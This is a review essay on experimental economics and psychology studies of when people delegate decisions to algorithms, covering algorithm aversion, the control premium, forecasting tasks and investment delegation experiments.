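# Laboratory experiments on human delegation to algorithms: what they have and have not established

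## What a delegation experiment measures

Delegating a decision to an algorithm means giving a computer program the authority to decide, so that its choice takes effect. Economists and psychologists study this in laboratories and online by letting paid participants either make a decision themselves or leave it to a program. In this research, "algorithm" covers statistical forecasting formulas, trading rules, image classifiers and, in recent work, language models, which are programs trained on text that can follow written instructions. The person who hands over the decision and bears the consequences is called the principal, and the human or machine that decides in the principal's place is called the delegate.

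Laboratory experiments are useful here because motives are hard to identify elsewhere. An investor who ignores an automated adviser may doubt the program, overrate his own judgement or simply like picking shares, and an outside observer sees the same trades in each case. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, says that one strength of the method is that it can separate beliefs (what people expect a system to do) from preferences (what they would want with those expectations held fixed). An experiment that records only the choice leaves the same ambiguity about motives.

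### Advice, delegation and being subject to a decision

A doctor who reads a program's suggested diagnosis and then writes her own is taking advice, because she can follow, change or ignore the suggestion. If she lets the program's diagnosis stand without looking at it, she has delegated. The patient is subject to the decision and chose neither arrangement. Researchers have often pooled people's responses to these three situations as if they reflected one attitude towards machines.

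In *We and It*, a review of 118 experiments, Chugunova and Sele (2020) sort the evidence by who holds the authority to decide, which helps explain some of its apparent contradictions. Participants tended to resist a machine that would replace a human decision-maker. They often accepted machine help, and sometimes preferred it to human help, when a person made the final decision. Chugunova and Sele call this a hypothesis that rests on relatively few studies. Their evidence on refusals to delegate also includes, as they acknowledge, a study in which people only weighed investment advice, so the sorting is not perfectly clean.

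Researchers also record different things. In an advice experiment, the participant typically gives an estimate, sees the algorithm's estimate and may revise their own, even slightly, and the researcher measures how far the answer moves. Delegation is usually all or nothing, and it removes the chance to catch an error in a particular case, so someone with information that the program lacks can sensibly use its advice and still refuse to let it decide. People who are subject to a decision don't make this choice, so researchers measure their acceptance, protest or effort instead. Chugunova and Sele cite a field experiment in which Alibaba warehouse workers thought pick-up lists fairer when an algorithm distributed them than when human managers did. This is not evidence of whether the managers would have delegated the task.

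Algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, is rejecting an algorithm where one would accept an equally good human, but many studies apply the term to any refusal of a better algorithm. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* collects definitions from the literature that describe different acts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose 2015 forecasting studies gave the phenomenon its name, wrote of forecasters who choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Two years later, Prahl and Van Swol wrote of the "irrational discounting of automation advice". Algorithm appreciation is the opposite pattern in advice-taking, in which people give a judgment more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person.

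Whether a study finds one or the other depends partly on its comparator, the alternative to the algorithm, which may be the participant's own decision or another person's. Chugunova and Sele discuss a replication of an airline-passenger forecasting task in which the comparator mattered. Overconfidence could lead participants to prefer their own forecasts to the model's, while participants who chose between the model and another person could favour the model. A participant who keeps her own forecast may have nothing against algorithms, since she might also have rejected another person's forecast.

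### A typical experiment

The basic design predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for roughly three quarters of a second each. About half contained a soldier in some degree of camouflage. For each photograph, the student said whether a soldier was there, rated her confidence, and then saw the answer of a "contrast detector", a program that searched for signs of a human figure. After the last photograph, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then made the delegation choice, deciding whether her own answers or the detector's would determine her pay for ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Among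 students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81 per cent kept their own answers.

Later experiments mostly keep the same order: a paid task, information about the algorithm's record, a choice to delegate or not, an outcome that results from the participant's or the algorithm's decision, and a payment that depends on the outcome. They vary the parts, and these variations matter. A participant may read the record as a percentage or watch the algorithm succeed and fail, and she may delegate one decision or a whole block of them. The stakes in the soldier experiment were at most 5 dollars, so a preference worth a dollar or two could easily determine whether a participant delegates.

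Four conventions of method bear on how far to believe any such result.

- Random assignment lets chance determine which participants see which version of the experiment, so that differences in behaviour between large groups are unlikely to come from differences between the people in them.
- Incentives tie the participant's earnings, or a real payment to someone else, to the choices made, so that expressing an attitude has a price.
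- Preregistration means that researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, which leaves them less room to select a convenient result afterwards.
- Deception, such as lying to participants about the algorithm's record, breaks the norms of experimental economics, partly because participants who expect lies stop responding to what the instructions say.

### The decision rule

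Suppose that a correct decision pays a prize V and a wrong one pays nothing. The participant succeeds with probability p and the algorithm with probability q. Keeping the decision is worth pV on average and delegating it is worth qV, so a participant who cares only about the payoff delegates when

qV > pV,

which is to say whenever the algorithm is the more accurate of the two. Attitudes to risk play no part, because both options offer the same prize and differ only in the chance of winning it.

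Now let the participant value control, for its own sake, at an amount c. She delegates only when

qV > pV + c.

The control premium is the payoff a person gives up to keep the decision, and c is the most she would give up. Dividing the condition by V gives q − p > c/V, so the algorithm's lead in accuracy has to exceed the value of control as a share of the prize. Higher stakes should produce more delegation if c stays fixed as the prize grows, but not if c grows in proportion to the prize.

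A single refusal to delegate does not show why the participant refused. Suppose V is 10 euros, p is 0.6 and q is 0.7. Keeping the decision is then worth 6 euros on average and delegating is worth 7, so a participant who refuses loses 1 euro in expectation, whatever her reason. She may value control itself, with c at 1.50 euros, which makes keeping the decision worth 7.50 euros to her. She may be overconfident, believing that her own success rate is 0.8 and that refusing gains her 1 euro. Or she may be willing to let another person decide but dislike letting a machine do it, with that dislike also worth 1.50 euros.

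A researcher could tell them apart with two further measurements. Before the choice, the researcher asks the participant how likely she is to succeed and pays her for an accurate estimate. The researcher also offers a human delegate with the same 0.7 record, either to the same participant or to others assigned at random.

| Reason for refusing the algorithm | Own success rate, as the participant believes it | Response to a human with a 0.7 record |
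|---|---|---|
| Values control at 1.50 euros | 0.6 | Refuses |
| Overconfident | 0.8 | Refuses |
| Dislikes algorithms, at 1.50 euros | 0.6 | Accepts |

A human delegate alone doesn't let researchers distinguish love of control from overconfidence, so they also need the belief measure. If they used only the belief measure, they couldn't tell love of control from dislike of algorithms. Even with both, a participant may doubt that a record of 0.7 will carry over to the next case, so a careful researcher also asks what the participant believes about q.

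An experiment needs to tell participants that both delegates have the same record, because people do not start with equal expectations of the two. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would have an imperfect aid for 200 trials and asked them to predict how many errors it would make. Students who expected a program predicted about 14 errors on average, and those who expected a previous participant's answers predicted about 46. If participants are not told the records, they may prefer the machine only because they believe it is better.

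Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had already studied much of this problem in operators who could switch between manual and automatic control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers and occasional faults. Operators' trust in the controllers and confidence in their own manual skill, combined with individual biases, explained 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in how much they used the automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, later argued for distinguishing trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because an operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* came closest to the decision rule. It distinguished "appraisal errors", in which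 operators misjudge what manual or automatic control would yield, from "action errors", in which they knowingly take the option with the lower expected outcome. Overconfidence is an appraisal error, and paying for control is an action error.

### Putting a price on control

The most direct way to estimate c is to measure beliefs first and then look for choices that those beliefs cannot explain. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) did this in the working-paper version of *The Control Premium*, with a human partner as the delegate. They randomly assigned participants, largely students at the University of Delaware, to one of two ten-question quizzes and matched each with an anonymous partner who would take the other quiz. Every participant previewed each of the twenty questions for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that she, or her partner, would answer it correctly.

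The payment rule for these estimates rewarded honesty. A computer drew a random probability. If the participant's estimate for a question was higher than the draw, she won 20 dollars if her answer was correct. Otherwise, she received a lottery that paid 20 dollars with the drawn probability. A participant who overstated her chances would sometimes bet on her answer when the lottery offered better odds, and one who understated them would make the reverse mistake.

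The participant learned about the main choices only after she had estimated how likely she and her partner were to answer their questions correctly. In each of ten choices, she picked between receiving 20 dollars if she answered one of her own questions correctly and receiving 20 dollars if her partner answered one of his correctly. The screen showed her two earlier estimates and nothing else about the questions, so a participant who gave up expected earnings to keep control could see how much she was giving up. She took the quiz after making all ten choices.

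*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports that people with the participants' beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions. The participants did so in 64.9 per cent. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets. The working paper, whose figures differ somewhat, also compares the participants with money-maximisers who have accurate beliefs. It attributes 66 per cent of the participants' excess self-reliance to overconfidence and 34 per cent to the control premium.

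In the invented example, 8 to 15 per cent of 6 or 7 euros is about 50 cents to just over 1 euro, and refusing the algorithm cost 1 euro. A participant who liked control only slightly more than the average student in Delaware would therefore have refused it even if she had no opinion about algorithms. Her refusal may not have been a mistake. Owens and colleagues point out that money lost through a false belief is easy to count as harm, but a person who gives up money for control may be getting something she wants.

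An average also hides people who would rather not choose. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) measured c differently. It used a series of choices to find two lotteries that a participant valued equally, then measured what she would pay to pick between them herself instead of leaving the pick to another person. Since she was indifferent between the lotteries, any payment reflected the wish to choose itself. Across 1,422 online participants, the average payment was 5.0 per cent of the expected value. While 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, 27.1 per cent would pay not to, so their c was negative. When a coin toss replaced the human delegate, the average payment fell by half but remained above zero.

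The coin-toss result suggests that c may be larger when people yield to another person than when they yield to a device, although a coin is a poor stand-in for a program that is good at its task. If c depends on who or what takes over, a researcher cannot measure it with a human partner and then subtract it from people's reluctance to delegate to an algorithm.

Experiments can measure resistance to an algorithm directly, in money. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, offered participants a menu that varied the monetary incentive for ceding control. In the invented example, the control-lover would switch once a bonus for delegating exceeded 50 cents, and the overconfident participant once it exceeded 1 euro. The participant who dislikes algorithms has the same 50-cent threshold as the control-lover, so the menu measures how strong the resistance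 is but not what causes it. In the experiment, information about the algorithm's performance made participants more willing to rely on it when ceding control was the costlier option, but they still used it too little.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two incentivised laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, and asked each participant separately about delegating to an AI agent and to a human agent. Participants underused both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. By the strict definition, that preference is the reverse of algorithm aversion. It fits a reason students gave in the soldier experiments, where 44 per cent of those with a human aid, against 17 per cent of those with the detector, justified relying on themselves by something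 like a moral obligation to earn their own reward. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf cautiously interpret their result as a general preference for keeping decisions. Overconfidence would also lead participants to underuse both agents, and it may persist even after they are told that an agent outperforms them.

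## Choosing between one's own forecast and a model's

Statistical formulas had outperformed human forecasters for decades, by 10 per cent on average in a review of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues, yet people often preferred the human forecast. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that this was because people are willing to use a formula only until they see it make mistakes, as any formula will when the outcome is hard to predict.

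### Seeing the model make mistakes

In the first of their five studies, 361 participants in a Wharton School laboratory played the part of admissions officers. They read the application data of real MBA students and forecast each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true answers, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, with $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38.

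Most participants chose the model when they had no information about its performance. Most of those who had seen it perform chose the human forecasts, including many who had just watched the model do better. Participants who had seen the human forecaster's errors were not significantly less likely to choose the human.

Three of the other studies varied the task or the alternative to the model. Dietvorst and colleagues report test statistics from which one can roughly estimate how much less often participants chose the model after seeing both forecasters perform than when they had not seen the model perform.

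| Study | Outcome to forecast | Alternative to the model | Participants | Implied fall in choice of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA students' success | Own forecasts | 361 | 37 to 41 percentage points |
| 3a | US states' rank in airline passengers | Own forecast | 410 | 12 to 13 points |
| 3b | US states' rank in airline passengers | Own forecast | 1,036 | 14 to 16 points |
| 4 | MBA students' success | Another participant's forecasts | 354 | 22 to 24 points |

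These ranges hold if between 30 and 70 per cent of participants in each comparison chose the model. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters. The reluctance to use the model appeared under three payment rules and was strongest when a forecast within 20 percentiles earned the dollar, apparently because the easier target made participants more confident in themselves.

The fall was much smaller in the airline task, where human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, than in the MBA task, where they were 15 to 29 per cent larger. People may be somewhat less likely to turn away from a model when its advantage is large and visible, although the airline studies also used online workers instead of laboratory participants. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a replication because similar studies before 3a had produced some weaker results. When they counted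 only the participants who had seen the model do better, the fall remained statistically significant in the larger Study 3b but not in Study 3a.

Study 4 matters most for interpretation because its participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Neither overconfidence in their own skill nor a wish to make the forecasts themselves can therefore explain why they used the model less after seeing it perform. Overall, though, they bet on the model more often than participants in Study 1, who had to give up their own forecasts to do so.

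### What participants learned from the errors

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Participants' confidence ratings support this. In all four studies that varied what participants saw, seeing the model perform lowered their confidence in it, but seeing the human perform lowered their confidence in the human in only one.

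In Study 1, participants overestimated both the model's accuracy and their own. The control group believed that the model's forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth 47 per cent of the time and their own 37 per cent, but the true figures, inferred from the bonuses, were about 18 and 14 per cent. Seeing both forecasters perform brought participants' estimates closer to the truth, at 37 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for themselves, but they still rated the model higher on average.

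The model's perceived lead had shrunk from about 10 percentage points to 5. Under the decision rule, a participant for whom having her own forecasts count was worth 7 cents per dollar of prize would have chosen the model before this experience and refused it afterwards, even if she had no special intolerance of a machine's mistakes. Participants who had seen only the model's results estimated 28 per cent for the model and 33 per cent for themselves. They had seen how hard the task was for the model but had not yet tried it themselves. These estimates are weak evidence about motives, because participants gave them after the choice and earned nothing for accuracy.

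In the airline task of Study 3b, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. The model actually ranked 6 perfectly, and participants ranked 2. Those who saw the model's results lowered their estimate for it to about 15, and those who saw their own results lowered their estimate for themselves to about 8. Both estimates fell by roughly half, so on this measure people learned proportionally about as much from their own errors as from the model's.

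Later work has nevertheless found the asymmetry again. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) compared human and algorithmic advisers in an incentivised online experiment. Participants relied equally on both when the adviser was unfamiliar, but once they were familiar with an adviser and had seen it err, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human. This effect was offset by showing participants that the adviser could learn.

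Dietvorst and colleagues had already found a possible reason for this asymmetry. Their participants rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If a formula never changes, its error today is evidence about all its later forecasts, whereas a person may improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and are more willing to use it when they see evidence of learning. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five incentivised studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more when these carried a "learning" label. The assumption that people improve with practice can also be wrong. In the 2015 MBA task, the average human error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice forecasts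 and the paid ones.

*Impact of the Decoy Effect on Algorithm Aversion* describes a test of another remedy, borrowed from marketing, in which a seller adds an unattractive option to make a similar one look better. Adding a decoy had no effect on choices between human forecasts and a robo-adviser's, either before or after participants had seen forecast errors.

How people respond to a bad outcome also depends on what the algorithm is for. In lottery choices that TWI Kreuzlingen's *trust in interactions with ai systems* describes, most people delegated from the start to an algorithm that maximised expected value, and clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to infer their preferences from earlier choices. A payoff of zero made people more likely to switch away from the algorithm that inferred preferences, but not from the one that maximised expected value. This may be because participants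 using the maximiser could know that the decision was right even though the draw was unlucky, whereas participants in the MBA task had no such assurance after a missed forecast.

### Forty rounds of feedback

Participants in the 2015 experiments chose only once, after at most 15 practice rounds. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 German students chose in each of 40 rounds whether to predict if a share price would rise or fall or to delegate the prediction to a "forecasting computer". A correct prediction earned 50 cents.

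The students knew that the price was the sum of four announced factors, each with a fixed weight, and a random shock. The factors alone would have moved the price by less than 10 euros in either direction. The shock was zero in 40 per cent of cases and otherwise 10, 20 or 30 euros up or down, with probabilities of 15, 10 and 5 per cent each way. The shock therefore reversed the direction set by the factors 30 per cent of the time. The computer followed the factors and was right the other 70 per cent of the time, as the instructions stated. Guessing was right about half the time, so relying on intuition instead of the computer cost a student 10 cents a round on average, or 4 euros over the experiment.

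| Rounds | Decisions delegated to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 25.2% |
| 6 to 10 | 42% |
| 11 to 15 | 46% |
| 21 to 40 | 51.1% |

Delegation fell from 28 per cent in the first round to 19 per cent in the third and then rose quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each visible error makes people less willing to delegate, since the algorithm would be wrong about 12 times in 40 on average. Unlike in 2015, students saw after each round what they had earned so far and how successful they would have been had they always delegated, so they could compare how much money the algorithm's mistakes and their own cost them.

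Delegation hardly changed over the last 20 rounds, and students still rejected the algorithm in almost half of their decisions. Filiz and colleagues count all of these rejections as algorithm aversion, but students who did the sums themselves could expect the same 70 per cent success rate as the algorithm, and five students did the sums themselves in every round. The experiment had no human delegate, so the rejections may equally reflect a preference for deciding oneself. It also had no group without feedback, so part of the earlier rise in delegation could have come from students who grew tired of multiplying.

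Delegation was also low at the start, before any error had occurred. In 2015, most participants without experience of the model chose it, but they knew only that thoughtful analysts had built it. The German students knew in advance that the computer would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A stated error rate may discourage people as much as seeing a mistake does, although a share-price chart also tempts people to trust their intuition.

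Money does not reliably encourage delegation either. *Trust in the machine* (Ferraz, Houf and colleagues, 2025) used a multi-armed bandit task, in which participants choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learn from the results. They could make each choice themselves or delegate it to an algorithm. The paper reports that payment reduced delegation, while full automation increased it. Higher stakes may lead people to think harder about the algorithm's record, as Filiz and colleagues hoped, or to want to decide for themselves.

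### The pull of small adjustments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who knew a model was imperfect were more likely to use it if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 laboratory participants to forecast the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test, and told all of them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both groups that could change the forecasts were also more accurate than the group that could not.

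A second experiment, with 816 workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, tested how much freedom this takes.

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 percentiles |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 percentiles |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 percentiles |

A change of 2 percentiles can reduce an average error of 17.5 only slightly, so participants probably did not want it mainly for accuracy. They also did not use all the adjustment they were allowed. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people want some control over the forecast and care little about how much, which fits the control premium. By the definitions used here, however, the adjustable model lies between delegation and advice, because participants who accept it give up most of the decision but can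 still change the model's answer.

A third experiment, with 818 online participants, examined whether people would keep using the model after they had used it once and learned how far their forecasts missed. In a second round, more than 80 per cent in every group still chose to use the model in some form. Among those who had been free to adjust it in the first round, 30 per cent chose to rely on it entirely, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that this comparison is not quite fair, because participants who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own and so received no feedback on their own skill.

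Limiting adjustments also improved accuracy. In the second round, people who chose the 10-percentile limit missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model's forecasts unchanged. People who chose to adjust freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied only on their own forecasts missed by 24.5. Participants chose these methods themselves, but groups offered the limited option also did better overall than groups offered the unlimited one.

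Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, replicated the finding that people use an algorithm more when they can change its output slightly. They also let participants influence the algorithm's input, which increased its use much less. It seems to matter that people can make a change, however small, after the forecast is made.

People who are free to adjust an algorithm's forecast can still misjudge how much to rely on it. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao let participants submit any number after seeing an algorithm's forecast of a stock price. Without a practice stage, participants relied on a poor algorithm about as much as on a good one. An organisation that lets employees adjust a model's forecasts may therefore increase the use of bad models as well as good ones.

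Being allowed to adjust forecasts makes people more willing to use them, whether the forecasts come from a model or a person. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered 2,014 participants either a model's forecasts or another person's, and told them that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised acceptance of the person's from 21 to 41 per cent and of the model's from 46 to 69 per cent. With or without adjustment, participants accepted the model's forecasts far more often than those of the equally accurate person, which is the reverse of algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

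### Why people can welcome a model's advice and refuse to delegate to it

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looks like the opposite of the 2015 result. Their participants showed algorithm appreciation when estimating from a picture and when forecasting songs' popularity and romantic attraction.

The usual measure in such experiments is

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

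A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. Suppose she first forecasts the 40th percentile, an algorithm advises 60, and she revises to 48. She has given the advice a weight of 0.4. If the same advice from a person would have moved her only to 46, a weight of 0.3, she appreciates algorithms by this measure. But her revised forecast is still closer to her first estimate than to the algorithm's. If an experiment made her choose between the two, she might well keep her own and be recorded as refusing the algorithm.

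In the 2015 experiments, participants became reluctant to use a model after seeing its results, whereas Logg and colleagues mostly measured reliance before any feedback. The two research programmes also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation was weaker when the alternative to an algorithm's estimate was the participant's own rather than another person's. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and lost accuracy as a result.

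In the student-test experiment, participants were reluctant to delegate to a model but willing to use the same model's advice. Only 32 per cent would hand over their forecasts entirely. Another group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it as they liked. Their answers were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for participants who forecast without seeing it. Seeing the model's number before forming a view probably anchored this group, but they plainly did not shun its advice.

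In the 2015 studies, most people without experience of the model chose it, so a general distrust of algorithms was never a good reading of the results. That reading spread through citation. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* collects several definitions, including one that attributes to Dietvorst and colleagues the finding that "humans distrust algorithm" and another that cites their later article for "a general algorithmic aversion". Logg and colleagues objected in a footnote that the original work concerned the effect of seeing an algorithm err, and that others cited it as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. Irlenbusch rejects both general aversion and general appreciation as accounts of the evidence.

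Language models give inconsistent answers when they take the place of human participants. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) adapted the 2015 betting task for eight models in mid-2024, repeated the work with six newer ones in January 2026, and reports opposing biases towards algorithms and human experts. This is a reason not to substitute language models for people in this field's experiments, and it is not evidence about what people do.

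In some settings, people are still reluctant to use an algorithm even when they know it is better. In the experiment reported in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, participants imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm with a 70 per cent chance of success or a human expert with a 60 per cent chance would provide its service. They rejected the algorithm more often when the service was driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases than when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Success paid the participant 4 euros whatever the service, so choosing the expert always lowered expected earnings by 40 cents, but the services differed in how much harm a mistake would do to the imagined customers. *When it really matters* (2026) reports the same pattern in a later laboratory experiment.

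## Keeping the decision, using a person or using an algorithm: investment and paid tasks

A participant who refuses an algorithm may dislike the machine, or she may be unwilling to hand the decision to anyone. Researchers can separate the two by changing what she chooses between. The decision rule needs two more symbols for this. As before, V is the prize, p her own chance of success, q the algorithm's, and c the value she puts on control. Let h be a human delegate's chance of success, and let d be what she would pay to have an equally accurate person decide in place of the program. If she prefers the program, d is negative. She then chooses

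- the algorithm over herself when qV > pV + c + d,
- the human delegate over herself when hV > pV + c, and
- the algorithm over the human delegate when qV > hV + d.

The last condition contains neither p nor c, so overconfidence and love of control cannot explain which delegate participants choose when they cannot decide for themselves. Only d and any difference in accuracy that they expect between the delegates can explain that choice.

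### A fund manager or an investment algorithm

Germann and Merkle (2023) ran an experiment at the University of Mannheim with 114 participants in twelve sessions. Participants received an online survey on the strengths of algorithms and human fund managers about four weeks before the sessions, a gap meant to keep the survey from influencing their later choices. On average, they expected an algorithm to earn higher returns and to be slightly better at adapting its approach. They expected a human to make better use of qualitative information and to cope better with events such as a financial crisis.

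In the laboratory, all participants answered twelve questions on finance and numeracy, and the top scorer in each session became the fund manager. The other 102 participants were investors, who could not trade for themselves. Before each of ten blocks of six investment decisions, each investor chose the manager or the algorithm to make the decisions for her.

Each decision was between a bond that paid 3 euros and a stock that paid either 5 euros or 1 euro. At the start of a block, the computer put the stock in a good or a bad state with equal probability. A good stock paid 5 euros 70 per cent of the time and a bad one 30 per cent of the time, so their expected payoffs were 3.80 and 2.20 euros. Nobody saw the state, but the payoffs gave clues to it. After a single payoff of 5 euros, the probability of the good state rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the stock's next payoff is worth

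0.7 × 3.80 + 0.3 × 2.20 = 3.32 euros,

which is more than the bond. After a single payoff of 1 euro, the same sum gives 2.68 euros, and the bond is better. The algorithm followed this logic throughout and chose at random when the two were level. The instructions told investors that it aimed to maximise expected return but not how.

Although the algorithm calculated perfectly, it chose the asset that then paid less in an average of 2.5 of the six decisions in each block. Investors saw these mistakes as they happened, along with the manager's choices and results, and after each block they saw how much the algorithm and the manager had each earned so far. The managers earned only 58 cents less per block than the algorithm, which averaged about 19 euros.

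| Investors' choices when both charged the same fee | Chose the algorithm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 56% | 46 to 66% |
| Blocks 4 and 5 | 44% | |
| Last two blocks | 63% | 57 to 70% |
| All ten blocks | 52% | 49 to 55% |

The first-block figure best reflects the experiment's precision. It makes a strong initial preference for the manager unlikely but is compatible with a slight one. With 102 people making one choice each, a researcher could reliably detect only a departure of about 14 percentage points or more from an even split. The interval for all ten blocks is as narrow as if the 1,020 choices were independent, but each investor chose ten times and everyone in a session watched the same manager, so the real uncertainty is larger.

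Varying the algorithm's fee provided a second test. The manager always cost 2 euros per block, and investors said which they would choose at each algorithm fee of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 euros. The computer then drew one of these fees and applied the investor's choice for it. Nobody received the fees, so investors had no reason to choose the manager out of generosity. In the first block, 13 per cent chose the manager when he cost 1 euro more than the algorithm, and 15 per cent chose the algorithm when it cost 1 euro more than the manager. At a difference of 2 euros, the shares were 6 and 5 per cent.

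These amounts are small compared with the control premium, which would be roughly 1.50 to 2.90 euros per block in Mannheim at the rate Owens and colleagues measured. If investors had disliked algorithms enough to pay that much to avoid them, many more would have paid for the manager.

### Expectations that could hide a dislike

The choice between two delegates still depends on both d and expected accuracy. Participants thought algorithms earned higher returns, yet only 56 per cent chose the algorithm at first. Some of those who did may have slightly disliked it but chosen it for the higher expected return.

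Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, proposes a way to tell whether aversion to algorithms comes from beliefs about their quality or from taste. In her model, a person judges a piece of work by combining a prior belief about the group that produced it, humans or algorithms, with a signal about the quality of this piece. The person approves the work if the resulting estimate is higher than their distaste for that group. The more precise the signal, the less the prior belief counts. Aversion therefore comes from beliefs if it fades as information improves, and from taste if it persists even when information is good.

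Antoniou tested this in a preregistered online experiment in which participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct. Participants learned whether the answers came from human economists or AI chatbots, and they did not systematically favour the humans. Antoniou found no sign that a belief in algorithms' ability was offsetting a distaste for them. However, participants only evaluated answers and did not delegate any decisions.

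The Mannheim investors did delegate, and they received better information over successive blocks. In the first block, investors whose opinion of algorithms was one step higher on the survey's five-point scale were 26.5 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm. By the final block, this difference had shrunk to about 6 points. If optimistic expectations had masked a dislike of algorithms, that dislike should have become visible as the expectations lost their influence. Instead, the algorithm's share rose to 63 per cent.

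### Whether investors left the algorithm sooner after losses

An extra euro in the algorithm's total earnings made investors about 3.3 percentage points more likely to choose it for the next block. An extra euro in the manager's total made them less likely to choose the algorithm by about the same amount. This counts against the idea that people judge algorithms by a harsher standard, but the analysis does not separate losses from gains.

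When the researchers did so, investors reacted 20 to 60 per cent more strongly to the algorithm falling behind than to its getting ahead. The difference was not statistically significant. It could also be explained by the algorithm falling behind less often and by smaller amounts, which made each euro of shortfall more unusual. Among investors who switched delegates, errors by the algorithm mattered slightly less than errors by the manager. The evidence against a harsher reaction to machine errors is weaker than the evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, because the study could have missed a moderate asymmetry.

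Much of this difficulty is absent in the fifth of the blocks where the manager and the algorithm made identical choices, and so identical mistakes. After these blocks, 51.6 per cent of investors chose the algorithm. If people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a person after the same error, the share should have been lower.

Timing may explain part of the contrast with Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, in which participants chose only once. The Mannheim investors also became less favourable to the algorithm at first. If the experiment had ended after five blocks, it would have finished with the manager modestly more popular than the algorithm.

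The later recovery was slow because investors responded mainly to delegates' luck. The researchers split each delegate's earnings into skill, meaning the expected return of the chosen asset given what was known at the time, and luck, meaning the remainder. When one delegate earned more than the other in a block, luck was the main reason 65 per cent of the time. Investors could see every choice the delegates made, but they responded strongly to luck and not detectably to skill. They did this with both people and programs.

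### When investors can also decide for themselves

The Mannheim design cannot show whether investors wanted to delegate at all. *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with finance professionals and members of the Swedish public, who acted as clients. Each client could keep an investment decision or pass it to an assigned delegate: an investment algorithm, a professional whose pay was aligned with the client's interests, or a professional on a fixed payment. Clients also stated the most they would pay to delegate and how much risk they wanted the delegate to take.

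Holzmeister and colleagues found that clients delegated most often to the algorithm, then to the professional with aligned pay, and least often to the one with fixed pay. The Mannheim researchers estimated the effect at 12 percentage points. All clients could instead decide for themselves, so a general reluctance to delegate cannot explain the differences between delegates. The gap between the two professionals shows that clients cared about motives. They may have favoured the algorithm partly because a program has no financial interest of its own. They also saw no track record for any delegate, so they may have thought the algorithm more skilful. Either reason would produce the ranking even if clients had no preference for algorithms as such.

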